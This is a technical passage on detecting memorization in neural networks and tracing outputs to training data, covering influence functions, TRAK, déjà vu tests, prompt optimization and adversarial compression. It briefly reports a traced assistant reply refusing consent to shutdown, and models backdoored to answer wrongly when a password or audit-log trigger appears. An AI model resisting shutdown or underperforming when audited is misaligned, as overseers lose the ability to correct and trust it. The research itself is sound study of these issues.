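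Meehan and colleagues also trained a generator on $X$ to turn embeddings into pictures. Given a patch of water from a training photograph, it produced a black swan much like the one in the original, but given a patch of water from an unfamiliar photograph, it produced only a generic waterbird. The generator had not trained on the original photograph, so it couldn't have reproduced it from memory. It did fill in the details of the feathers, however, so the picture is evidence that the encoder linked this water to a black swan, not that it stored the photograph's pixels.

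*Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second encoder with a simpler model that predicts the object directly from the background. One version is an ordinary classifier trained on background crops. Another detects objects in the crop and combines the odds that each one implies. For example, if mirrors appear behind lipsticks three times as often as in backgrounds generally, detecting a mirror triples the estimated chance of a lipstick.

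These versions gave similar total amounts of memorization to the original test, but the reference models agreed on what the background alone could reveal for only about 40 percent of individual photographs. The simpler test is therefore useful for comparing encoders but poor evidence about photograph 412. It can also test published encoders, whose developers trained them on all of ImageNet without holding out a second half. The published encoders showed less memorization than encoders trained on a subset of 300,000 photographs.

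Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the test to models that match images with captions. Given a caption, their version checks whether the model can recover objects that appear in the training image but not in the caption. The baseline is again a second model that never saw the pair, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) explains. They found significant memorization in models trained on up to 50 million pairs. *Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that counting objects misses other things a model might memorize, such as how the objects are arranged, and that a suitable public collection of images may not exist.

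A similar test could work for the lipstick unit. The researcher would erase the lipstick from the photograph of the green lipstick, then optimize only the erased pixels to maximize the lipstick score. If a network trained on the photograph fills the gap with a green lipstick and networks trained without it produce red ones, the color probably comes from the photograph. If they all produce green, the color may come from the background, the other training photographs or the prior.

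### Finding the same unit after retraining

Each of these designs requires identifying the same unit in every network. Labels identify the class outputs, but hidden units have no labels, and neuron 90 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 90 in another. A researcher could run the same held-out photographs through both networks and pair the units whose responses are most strongly correlated.

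Such matching works best for units that represent general concepts. A unit that responds only to photograph 412 may hardly respond to any held-out photograph, so it would have no good match even in another network trained on photograph 412. Adding edited copies of the photograph to the matching set would help find a match. But the unit's absence from one retrained network would still be weak evidence that it memorized the photograph, because units can differ between networks trained on the same data, just as Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders learned different features from different random starts. Stronger evidence would be a unit that appears in most networks trained on the photograph and in none trained without it.

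The researcher should measure the effect of random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples, before changing the data. Suppose that optimized images from networks with the same data but different seeds have an average similarity of 0.60. If removing photograph 412 lowers the similarity between old and new images to 0.58, the photograph probably matters little. If the similarity falls to 0.35, the image depends heavily on the photograph. If different seeds alone give an average similarity of only 0.20, the images vary so much that the test may miss even a strong effect. Using the same seed in both networks doesn't remove this problem, since a small change in the data can still change the course of training.

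The leave-out, split-half and déjà vu experiments measured labels, generated images and embeddings, not feature visualizations. Nguyen and colleagues came closer in 2016 with their overfitted networks, but they didn't report whether pictures from the network trained on all of ImageNet resembled photographs left out of the overfitted networks' training data. That comparison would also have needed a different generator, since theirs was trained on all of those photographs.

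## Tracing an output or a unit back to its training data

Retraining can show that an optimized image depends on a photograph, but the researcher first has to choose which photograph to leave out. Training-data attribution finds candidates with much less computation. It uses one trained network, or a handful, to estimate how much each training example raised or lowered a chosen quantity, such as the activation of the lipstick unit.

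### From retraining to a derivative

Suppose training finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $N$ examples. Let one example $x_i$ count for slightly more by giving it an extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big( J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(x_i, \theta) \big)$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds a second copy of the example, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes it. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla J + \epsilon \nabla L(x_i) = 0$. Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

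$$H \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(x_i) = 0$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. Solve for $d\theta^*/d\epsilon$, and the chain rule gives the rate at which any quantity $f$ measured on an input $z$ would change:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x_i) = -\nabla f(z)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(x_i)$$

This is the influence function, which comes from 1970s statistics. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Read from the right, the formula starts with the direction in which the example pulls the weights, $-\nabla L(x_i)$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ turns that pull into a movement, which is large in directions that barely raise the loss on the other examples and small in directions that raise it sharply. Finally, $\nabla f(z)$ converts the movement into a change in $f$. A positive score means that giving the example more weight would raise $f$.

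### Choosing what to measure

For a unit, $f$ can be the unit's activation on the optimized image $x^*$, with the image held fixed. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses $f = v \cdot a(x)$ for a direction $v$ in some layer of a language model, where $a(x)$ is the layer's activations on an ordinary test input $x$.

Holding the image fixed may seem wrong, because a retrained network would produce a different image. But at the top of a peak, a small change in the image makes no difference to the search objective, so to first order only the direct effect of the weights changes the peak's height. The peak can still move sideways. A photograph could determine the color of the lipstick's tube while having almost no influence on how strongly the unit responds. To trace the appearance, one would also need to know how the image moves:

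$$\frac{dx^*}{d\epsilon} = -\big[\nabla_x^2 (a - R)\big]^{-1} \big(\nabla_\theta \nabla_x a\big)\, \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}$$

where $R$ is the penalty for looking unnatural. This follows from differentiating the condition that $a - R$ has zero slope at $x^*$. It requires inverting a second large matrix, and it fails if retraining would send the search to a different peak altogether.

The scores also apply only to the network whose gradients were used to compute them. If a generator produced a near-copy of photograph 412, the classifier's scores don't show how the photograph got into the generator. If most of the activation comes from a faint texture, the scores mainly explain the texture.

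### Making the calculation affordable

A network with 4 million weights has a Hessian with 16 trillion entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, avoided computing it with a series of approximations:

1. They replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant to its diagonal so that it could be inverted.
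2. They treated each layer as independent of the others.
3. Within a layer, they built the curvature from two small matrices, one for activations and one for gradients, as Merullo and colleagues later did. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it reduces a trillion entries to two million.
4. They kept the directions that this factorization gives and measured the curvature along each one again.

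The first three steps make up a method called K-FAC, and the fourth turns it into EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work with influence functions had 300 million.

TRAK makes the gradients smaller instead. A random matrix $P$ compresses each gradient from millions of numbers to a much shorter list, and the calculation then uses the compressed versions. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, write it as

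$$(P^\top \nabla f)^\top\, (P^\top H P)^{-1}\, P^\top \nabla L(x_i)$$

apart from the sign convention. Random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so gradients that pointed the same way before compression still do afterwards. A researcher can compress the gradients of a million photographs once, store them, and reuse them for many outputs. TRAK also averages its scores over several networks, which makes them depend less on one network's random start.

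A third approach reverses the question. Instead of asking how each example would change an output $z$, attribution by unlearning makes the model slightly worse at producing $z$ and checks which training examples it now handles worse too. Suppose the unlearning step moves the weights by $\eta H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. The loss on training example $x_i$ then changes by approximately

$$\eta\, \nabla L(x_i)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

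Because $H$ is symmetric, this is the influence function with $f = -L(z)$, up to a constant factor. But the researcher only has to run each training example through the model before and after the step, without computing its gradient. The method suits image generators, which have a loss for any image they produce. For a classifier, one could lower the unit's activation on the optimized image and see which photographs the classifier gets worse at. The step has to be small or well targeted, because a crude one damages the whole model and raises the loss on unrelated photographs.

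### Few examples or thousands

According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, if a language model spliced its answers together from training text, the most influential passages should express thoughts nearly identical to those in the answers. If the passages share only a theme with the answers, the model has probably learned something more abstract. Similarly, for an optimized image, influence concentrated on one photograph and its duplicates would suggest memorization, while influence spread over thousands of different photographs would suggest a learned concept.

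One way to quantify this is an effective number of examples. Let $p_i$ be example $i$'s share of the total positive score, and compute

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If $n$ examples have equal shares, the measure equals $n$. It is an illustration and not an established test for memorization. The table applies it to two invented lists of scores, each adding up to 100.

| Picture | Scores | $\sum p_i^2$ | Effective number |
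|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of photograph 412 | 60 for the photograph, 15 for each of two duplicates, 0.01 for each of 1,000 others | 0.405 | 2.5 |
| Typical lipstick | 0.15 for each of 500 photographs, 0.05 for each of 500 others | 0.00125 | 800 |

Merging the duplicates with photograph 412 lowers the first effective number to 1.2. This step is essential when there are many duplicates. If a shop had uploaded the photograph 1,000 times and the copies shared all the influence equally, the effective number without merging would be 1,000, higher than for the typical lipstick.

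The text of the top-scoring training sequences can reveal memorization even when their scores are low. To check that their method could detect memorization, Grosse and colleagues chose six famous passages that the model could complete. The top 100 sequences for these passages all contained nearly identical text, but the highest score was 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address and only 0.009 for Tolstoy's line about happy families. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7, so another copy of the top Tolstoy sequence would raise it by less than 1 percent. The model had memorized the line, but probably from so many sources that no single one had much effect.

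Noise can also make concentrated influence look spread out. Suppose photograph 412 has a score of 10 and the other million photographs have no influence, but errors give half of them scores of 0.0001 and the other half −0.0001. The positive errors add up to 50, so photograph 412 accounts for only a sixth of the positive total, and the effective number is 36 instead of 1. Grosse and colleagues warn of the same distortion in their own totals.

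Even a correct effective number of 1 doesn't prove memorization, because a unit that learned the color green from the only green lipstick in the training set could have the same number.

### Influential text, from small models to large

Grosse and colleagues compared four language models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they traced an AI assistant's reply that it didn't consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer seems lonely and asks its crew to stay. English passages also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of the reply in larger models.

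In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the output. Each scan covered several million sequences, so the top 1 percent still included tens of thousands. Apart from famous quotations and prompts that targeted memorization, Grosse and colleagues found no clear cases of the assistant copying a whole sentence or the flow of a paragraph. They searched only part of the training data and used only some of each model's weights, so they could have missed such cases.

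These 2023 results rest largely on people reading lists of influential passages and judging how they relate to the output, but a passage can look relevant without having taught the model anything. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as the grammar of reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"), and separated out all the training sentences that contained it. They then trained one model on everything and another without those sentences, to confirm that the first model had learned the property from them. Finally, they checked whether attribution methods ranked those sentences highly for outputs that depended on the property.

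Sindlinger and colleagues tested three tracing methods on models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property being traced. The kind of relevance varied with the method, the size of the model and the property. Earlier studies that they review had mixed success in tracing facts. In one, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. In another, BM25, a standard search method based on matching words, found such documents better than an influence method did.

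Influence lists are useful for finding candidate training examples, but the top example may share with the output only a feature other than the one being traced. A photograph could rank first for the lipstick picture because both have a white background.

Comparing scores for two outputs can reduce this problem. Sindlinger and colleagues score each training example on the correct sentence and on a sentence that differs only in the property, then subtract the second score from the first. For the lipstick picture, one could subtract the scores for a version with a plain cap from those for the version with the scratch. A photograph that contributed only a white background would then rank lower, while one that contributed the scratch would stay near the top.

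### Tracing concepts in images

The output of an image generator usually combines several concepts, and attributing the whole image mixes them together. Park and colleagues give the example of a pencil drawing of Pikachu, for which TRAK mostly finds other pencil drawings. Their method, Concept-TRAK, chooses an $f$ that isolates the character. It compares the model's predictions for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing", and traces the difference back to the training data. The top results are then images of Pikachu.

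Concept-TRAK did better than earlier methods at attributing individual concepts on three benchmarks, including one made from celebrity faces. At least one of these, AbC, is a retrieval test, which measures whether a method ranks the right training images highly. Removing those images and retraining the model would give stronger evidence than a high ranking that the output depends on them.

Park and colleagues also note that attribution for diffusion models is very sensitive to the choice of loss. Influence functions are derived using the loss that the model was trained on, but that loss involves random noise, so its gradients are unreliable unless the researcher averages over many draws. One earlier method, D-TRAK, worked better with the squared size of the model's output, which does not measure error. This substitution is useful in practice, but it weakens the argument that the scores are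 trustworthy because they approximate retraining.

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested attribution for classifiers by retraining. They trained networks on a tenth of ImageNet and looked for two concepts in the hidden layers: snakes, and sharp transitions between fine detail and smooth areas. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction separating images with the concept from images without it. They used TRAK to find the training images that most influenced the probe's outputs, removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and retrained the networks. Probes on the retrained networks detected both concepts as accurately as before.

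Konz and colleagues conclude that the concepts depend on many examples rather than a special few. That is plausible, but their test had a weakness. They removed images from the networks' training data but not from the probes'. The snake probe learned from about 2,200 snake images, and it may be able to find a suitable direction in any reasonable set of visual features. The experiment therefore shows that a network's features can still separate snakes from other images, but not that the network would form the same snake unit without the removed images. The test for the other concept used only 20 images.

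### Tracing units and testing the result

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) trace the behavior of individual parts of a language model to its training data. They focus on two kinds of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated patterns, so if "A B" appeared earlier in a text, it raises the probability of "B" when "A" appears again.

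For a previous-token head, $f$ is the head's average attention to the preceding token in random sequences. For an induction head, $f$ is how much the head raises the score of the token that would continue the pattern. Chen and colleagues calculate the gradients and curvature only for the head's own weights. This reduces the compute needed and excludes influence on other parts of the model, but it ignores effects that reach the head through earlier layers.

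They tested the scores by retraining models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored about a million training samples from the period when the head formed. Retraining the model without the 100,000 highest-scoring samples delayed or weakened the head, and retraining it with extra copies of them made the head form sooner. Removing or duplicating randomly chosen samples had little effect. Many of the top samples contained highly repetitive text, such as XML files and strings of repeated characters. But repetition alone didn't explain the result, because adding other samples matched for repeated word sequences and other properties had a weaker effect.

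The top 10 percent of samples accounted for up to half of the positive influence, but they mainly affected how fast the head formed. The models with and without the interventions eventually reached similar scores for the head, and the head kept developing even when Chen and colleagues masked 95 percent of the samples during part of training. One would expect this of a general mechanism that much of the training data supports. A near-copy of one photograph should behave very differently, because removing the photograph and its duplicates should prevent the near-copy altogether.

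Chen and colleagues say that their method also applies to neurons and to the features of sparse autoencoders, but their causal evidence is limited to attention heads. For neurons, they only suggest a suitable $f$. For autoencoder features, they show top samples, such as mathematical notation for one feature and text with many line breaks for another, but they report no retraining.

Kowal and colleagues come closer to testing a feature direction, using one associated with "evil" answers. They fine-tuned language models on datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, including bad medical advice and insecure code, then ranked the examples by their influence on the direction. Retraining without the top examples made the models' answers less evil, as judged by another language model. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent sometimes made the answers much more evil than training on the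 full set did. On the insecure-code data, the evil score rose from about 1 to roughly 10 out of 100. They measured the models' answers after retraining, so the experiment is better evidence about behavior than about the direction itself.

They also show that dropping the curvature and some other terms reduces the method to the dot product of $v$ with the gradient of the training loss at that layer. Simplifying further leaves $v \cdot a(x_i)$, the unit's response to the training example. Ranking examples by this response is the familiar method of looking at the training images that activate a unit most. It ran about 20 times faster than an influence function and often worked well, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data were very different from the test questions, as with mathematics problems that contained mistakes.

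In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) build on the method of Chen and colleagues to trace a behavior that no known unit controls. They modeled a language model's tendency to refuse requests as a weighted sum of 75 autoencoder features, then measured how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the weights. Some examples mainly affected features they weren't meant to affect. Retraining without those examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with using all 200. However, the weighted sum was a poor model of refusal. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it was right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for always guessing the more common answer.

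### Why memorized examples are the hardest case

The influence function assumes that removing an example changes the weights only slightly. That is least true of a memorized example. Suppose a weight $w$ matters only for the photograph of the green lipstick, and training minimizes

$$\log(1 + e^{-w}) + 0.005\,w^2$$

where the first term is the loss on the photograph and the second is weight decay. The minimum is at $w = 3.36$. There the photograph's gradient has a size of 0.0336 and the curvature is 0.0424, so the formula predicts that removing the photograph would lower $w$ by $0.0336/0.0424 = 0.79$. In fact $w$ would fall to zero, because only the weight decay would remain. The estimate is less than a quarter of the true change.

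Now suppose 100 photographs of red lipsticks depend on the weight in the same way. The minimum is at $w = 7.23$, and the formula predicts that removing one photograph would lower $w$ by 0.0088, which is almost exactly right. But the 100 estimates add up to only 0.88, while removing all 100 photographs would again lower $w$ to zero. A group such as the forty studio shots of one product can therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of its members' scores.

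The ranking is still correct in this example, since 0.79 is much larger than 0.0088. In real networks, even the ranking is less certain, because the derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, and the standard ways of making $H$ invertible change what the formula estimates. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match retraining poorly, so they tested their approximations against a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. This is the change that would result from giving an example more weight while keeping the network close to its current weights and outputs. The study behind this target, described in Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points*, recommends it over leave-one-out retraining as a benchmark. The target can be used to check whether the calculation is accurate, but it measures only an example's effect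 near the current network. A photograph that sent training in a different direction early on might have little influence in this sense, even though the final picture depends on it.

Retraining is also a noisy way to check a single example's score, because random starts change the result too. Removing a larger group, as Chen and colleagues did, gives a clearer signal but doesn't validate the score of any one example in it.

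The formula can also score examples the network never saw. Grosse and colleagues used this to test invented sentences, and found that a sentence had almost no influence if its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the output. Because unseen examples can get scores too, a high score doesn't prove dependence on an example. A held-out photograph that looks just like photograph 412 could score even higher, because the network hasn't fitted it and its gradient is larger as a result. Scoring similar held-out photographs would show how high a score can get from resemblance alone.

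Examples with large gradients can rank highly for almost any output. Sindlinger and colleagues prevent this by scaling every gradient to the same length. But when Habibi and colleagues scaled their scores by gradient size, the new scores had a correlation of −0.80 with the old ones and reversed the expected order of harmful and harmless examples. They therefore left the scores unscaled. Scaling could also hide memorization, because unusual and mislabeled photographs tend to have large gradients, and Feldman and Zhang found that classifiers mostly memorize such photographs.

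A better check is to compare the rankings for several units. If photograph 412 ranks at the top for the lipstick, school bus and terrier units, it probably just has a large gradient. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the samples chosen for one induction head scored about ten times higher on induction heads than on most other heads.

Different methods can also disagree about the same data. On three of the four datasets that Kowal and colleagues used, their scores correlated with those of ordinary influence functions at only 0.37 to 0.45. Some disagreement is expected, because one method traces a direction and the other a particular answer. For a single optimized image, two methods with the same $f$ should at least agree on the top few photographs before a researcher uses computing time on retraining. The researcher can then retrain several networks without those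 photographs and their duplicates, and several others without an equal number of similar lipstick photographs that scored low. If the near-copy disappears only in the first group, the methods identified its source correctly.

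## Optimized and extracted text

Much of the difficulty with images is deciding whether two of them match. This is easier with text, where a language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 and a researcher can check whether an output and a training passage are identical. But searching for an optimized text is harder, because activation maximization can't change "lipstick" gradually into "mascara" the way it can make a pixel slightly redder.

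An exact match is also weaker evidence of memorization in text than in photographs. Two separate photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, but many people independently write phrases like "thank you for your patience". A language model can likewise produce a string it never saw if the string is predictable enough. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that adds two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before.

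### Fluent dreaming

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, adapted activation maximization to text. Their method looks for the text $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximizes

$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $f$ is the unit's activation and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The average of $-\log p$ is the cross-entropy, which is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. The second term is therefore a prior, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

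The search starts with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, each paired with one of eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. For each prompt, it computes a gradient as if the choice of token could vary continuously, which gives a rough estimate of how much each possible swap would help. It then picks the 512 most promising tokens for each position, creates 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token swapped, and runs the variants through the model to get their true scores. It keeps the best variant for each value of $\lambda$ and repeats the process 300 times. Because the search often gets stuck, it discards all but one prompt every 30 rounds and rebuilds the group. It produces texts ranging from fluent ones that activate the unit weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly.

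Thompson and colleagues ran this search 60 times on a neuron in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B, a language model trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection. The neuron responded strongly to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed the pattern.

Optimized prompts with a cross-entropy of about 4 reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the 64 passages that activated the neuron most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. That cross-entropy is close to the Pile's average of 3.7 for passages of this length.

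### What it means to beat the training text

The range of wordings is good evidence that the neuron represents something general, since a neuron that had memorized one passage would be unlikely to respond to both a Spanish word and a typing error. The higher activations are much weaker evidence. At about four bytes per token, 500 million tokens are less than 1 percent of the Pile, and the rest could easily contain a passage that activates the neuron more strongly. The search can also combine several triggers in one prompt. Thompson and colleagues compare phrases such as "ie for example" to adversarial attacks on a neuron that checks for several expressions at once.

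They also ran the search on 50 random directions in each of seven layers. A random direction probably doesn't represent any particular concept. Even so, when fluency didn't matter, the optimized prompts aligned with these directions more closely than the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When the prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6, the Pile passages did slightly better. The search can therefore exceed every training passage for almost any direction, whether or not the model uses that direction.

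The strongest prompts may also be unrepresentative of what a neuron responds to. At activations below 5, the "example" neuron responded to many prompts that had nothing to do with examples. For another neuron, in the third layer, the search again found prompts with higher activations than the best passage from the Pile. These prompts mixed list numbers, words for components and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues couldn't work out what the neuron represented.

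The fluency term can favor memorized passages, just as an image generator can favor memorized photographs. Thompson and colleagues measured fluency with Pythia-12B, the model they were studying. If a memorized passage has a cross-entropy of 1 and an ordinary one has 3.7, then with $\lambda = 1$ the memorized passage starts with an advantage equal to 2.7 units of activation, about twice the margin by which the optimized prompts beat the Pile. A near-copy found this way could show that the model had memorized the passage without showing that the unit was involved. The method can also measure fluency with a second model that uses the same tokens, which would remove the advantage if that model had not been trained on the passage.

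### Newer searches

Changing one token at a time works badly when a word consists of two tokens, because changing either one alone usually produces nonsense. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *ContextBench* by letting other language models rewrite several tokens at once. One version of their search periodically uses GPT-4o to write new variants of its prompts. The other keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second model fill in most of the rest.

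They tested the searches on 205 features from sparse autoencoders, counting only prompts within a fixed range of fluency. For about 95 to 97 percent of the features, the original search and both new versions found prompts that activated the feature more strongly than the top examples from a training corpus. GPT-4o alone, given those examples and a description of the feature, did so for only 17 percent. In some cases the optimized text corrected the impression that the training examples gave. The top examples for one feature suggested that it represented recent celebrities, but optimized prompts about famous people from the past activated it more, which showed that the concept was broader.

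The same flexibility lets a search satisfy its objective in unintended ways. In one task, Graham and colleagues searched for a sentence that would make the model describe a politician's healthcare plan as "rash". The search produced near-nonsense about shingles and fever, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense.

Graham and colleagues also tested whether a search could find something they knew a model had learned. They trained models to answer science questions incorrectly whenever the prompt contained a password, then searched for prompts that caused incorrect answers. The original search found a one-token password in 5.1 percent of attempts and never found a password of two or three tokens. They attribute these failures to the search getting no signal until the prompt contains the whole password. A search would have the same difficulty with a unit that responds only to a complete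 memorized sentence, so failing to find such a sentence is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized one.

In a related experiment, the hidden trigger was a system log indicating that someone was auditing the model. Searching for incorrect answers again failed to find it. The researchers then trained a probe to detect the trigger inside the model and optimized prompts to maximize the probe's output. These prompts caused incorrect answers nearly every time. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for unknown memorized text wouldn't have.

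*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) improved the starting point. It builds several separate groups of prompts from likely next tokens, then refines them by swapping tokens. It reached a higher activation than the search by Thompson and colleagues on 78.6 percent of 486 autoencoder features of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The older methods depended heavily on chance. Across repeated runs of one of them from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by about a fifth of the highest activation in the reference text.

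Cardoso and colleagues also had three people rate how easy prompts for 60 features were to understand, and found that a fluency penalty didn't significantly improve the ratings. Without the penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.645), whereas Nguyen and colleagues had found no such relationship for images in 2016. But the people rating the prompts saw an explanation of each feature and its strongest dataset examples, and they reserved the top rating for prompts that clearly matched those examples. A near-copy of a training passage could have received the top rating, so these ratings can't distinguish memorization from a learned concept.

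### When the prompt supplies the answer

A researcher can also choose a passage and search for a prompt that makes the model output it. But the prompt may contain the passage and ask the model to repeat it, and an optimized prompt can supply the passage less visibly. Morris and colleagues point out that people can get language models to output almost any string, so outputting a string doesn't prove that the model memorized it.

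Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed comparing the length of the output with the length of the prompt. For a target text $y$, they define the adversarial compression ratio as

$$\mathrm{ACR}(y) = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{\text{number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces } y}$$

If the shortest prompt that produces a 30-token quotation has 6 tokens, the ratio of quotation length to prompt length is 5. If the shortest prompt has 45 tokens, the ratio is 0.67, and the prompt may have supplied everything in the quotation. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat a text from the training data as memorized if its ratio is above 1.

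There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the search starts with five random tokens and optimizes them to produce the target. If this works, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. The shortest prompt found this way may not be the shortest that exists, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true ratio.

In Pythia-1.4B, 47 of 100 famous quotations had a ratio above 1. Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data had lower ratios on average, and some of those with ratios above 1 followed a formula common on the internet, such as a one-line description of a historic building. None of the 100 strings of random tokens had a ratio above 1, and neither did any of the tested sentences from news articles published after the model's training.

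The result for random strings was almost guaranteed. The test always takes the model's most probable next token, so each prompt produces only one output. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as prompts of nine tokens or fewer. Therefore, at most about one in 50,000 random ten-token strings can have a ratio above 1, whatever the model has learned.

The news sentences are a more informative test because ordinary text is much more predictable. At the Pile's average cross-entropy of 3.7, a token carries about 5 bits of information, whereas a freely chosen prompt token can carry nearly 16. In principle, a prompt a third as long as a sentence could contain enough information to specify that sentence. The search found no such prompts for the unseen news, perhaps because the model can't decode prompts that compact, or because the search isn't good enough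 to find them. A better search might raise the ratios of unseen text above 1, so anyone who changes the search should test it on unseen text again.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase the famous quotations. The share with a ratio above 1 fell from 47 to 11 percent, which they interpret as a sign that the ratio measures memorization of exact wording. But the training data probably didn't contain most of these paraphrases word for word, so some of the 11 percent may be false positives on text that closely resembles something famous.

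The test fails more clearly on predictable text. The list of numbers from 1 to 1,000 has an enormous ratio because a short request produces it, although the model may have learned to count without memorizing that list. Schwarzschild and colleagues exclude such cases because they are mainly interested in creative works. They also discuss requiring the model to compress a text more than an ordinary compression program does, and many fewer of their samples pass this stricter threshold. As with images, the most direct control would be to run the same search on a similar model trained without the text.

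The ratio can also reveal memorization that other tests miss. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then trained it to forget 5 percent of this data. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model gave none of those answers exactly when asked the questions, but a considerable share of the answers still had ratios above 1. A model can therefore stop reproducing fine-tuning text while much of the information remains in its weights.

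### Completing text after its removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues used retraining to check the common completion test, in which a model has to continue a training passage exactly. They trained language models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and looked for 50-token passages that the models completed exactly when given the first 25 tokens. A model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 150,000 of them. They then removed every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

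The new models still completed up to 40 percent of the removed passages. When the researchers also removed all text that shared any run of five tokens with the passages, which eliminated about 31 percent of the training data, the figure fell to about 1 percent.

Near-duplicates explain many of the remaining completions. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for text similar to a random sample of the passages, and found near-duplicates of every passage in the sample. An exact filter can miss a copy that differs by a single character, and the model can still learn nearly the whole passage from that copy.

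Shared fragments and templates can have the same effect. One passage came from a genealogy page about the surname Mienert-barth. That name must be extremely rare, but the model could have learned the standard wording from pages about other surnames and copied the name from the prompt.

Other passages follow a pattern that the model can continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. These made up a larger share of the completions under the stricter filters, because a model can still count after the copies are removed. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model composing an original passage that happened to match the removed one.

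They also showed that a model can reconstruct a passage entirely from damaged copies. They took texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent to have been in the models' training data, created up to 2,000 altered versions of each, and fine-tuned models on those versions. Even a model with 500 million weights learned one text exactly when about half the tokens in each version had been replaced with random ones. The replacements fell in different places in each version, so the correct token at any position was still the most common one. Cutting another text into pieces of 25 tokens was much more effective at preventing reconstruction. When reconstruction succeeded, the passage was in some sense stored in the weights, although no training document contained it and removing any one document would have made little difference.

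Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated the removal experiment while retraining OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. They removed all exact copies of 1,000 passages that the original model could complete, and the new model still completed 74.4 percent of the passages. (A more detailed account in the paper gives only "above 60%".) The figure is probably high because many of the passages were software licenses or other standard text, which appears in slightly different forms on many pages.

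The passages the new models failed to complete may not all have depended on the removed copies. The researchers chose passages that one model had completed, and another model trained on the same data might not have completed them all. Bordt and Pawelczyk saw similar variation within one training run, where the original model completed the most passages at the saved stage they had used to select them. Measuring the effect of removal would require a second model that trained on the passages but started from different random weights.

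### What counts as a match

A researcher has to define a match before saying that a text was "in the training data". An exact test looks for the whole string or for a shared run of some length. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI used runs of 50 characters to check GPT-4's training data for test questions, while Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Searching for shorter runs finds more copied text but also more coincidental matches.

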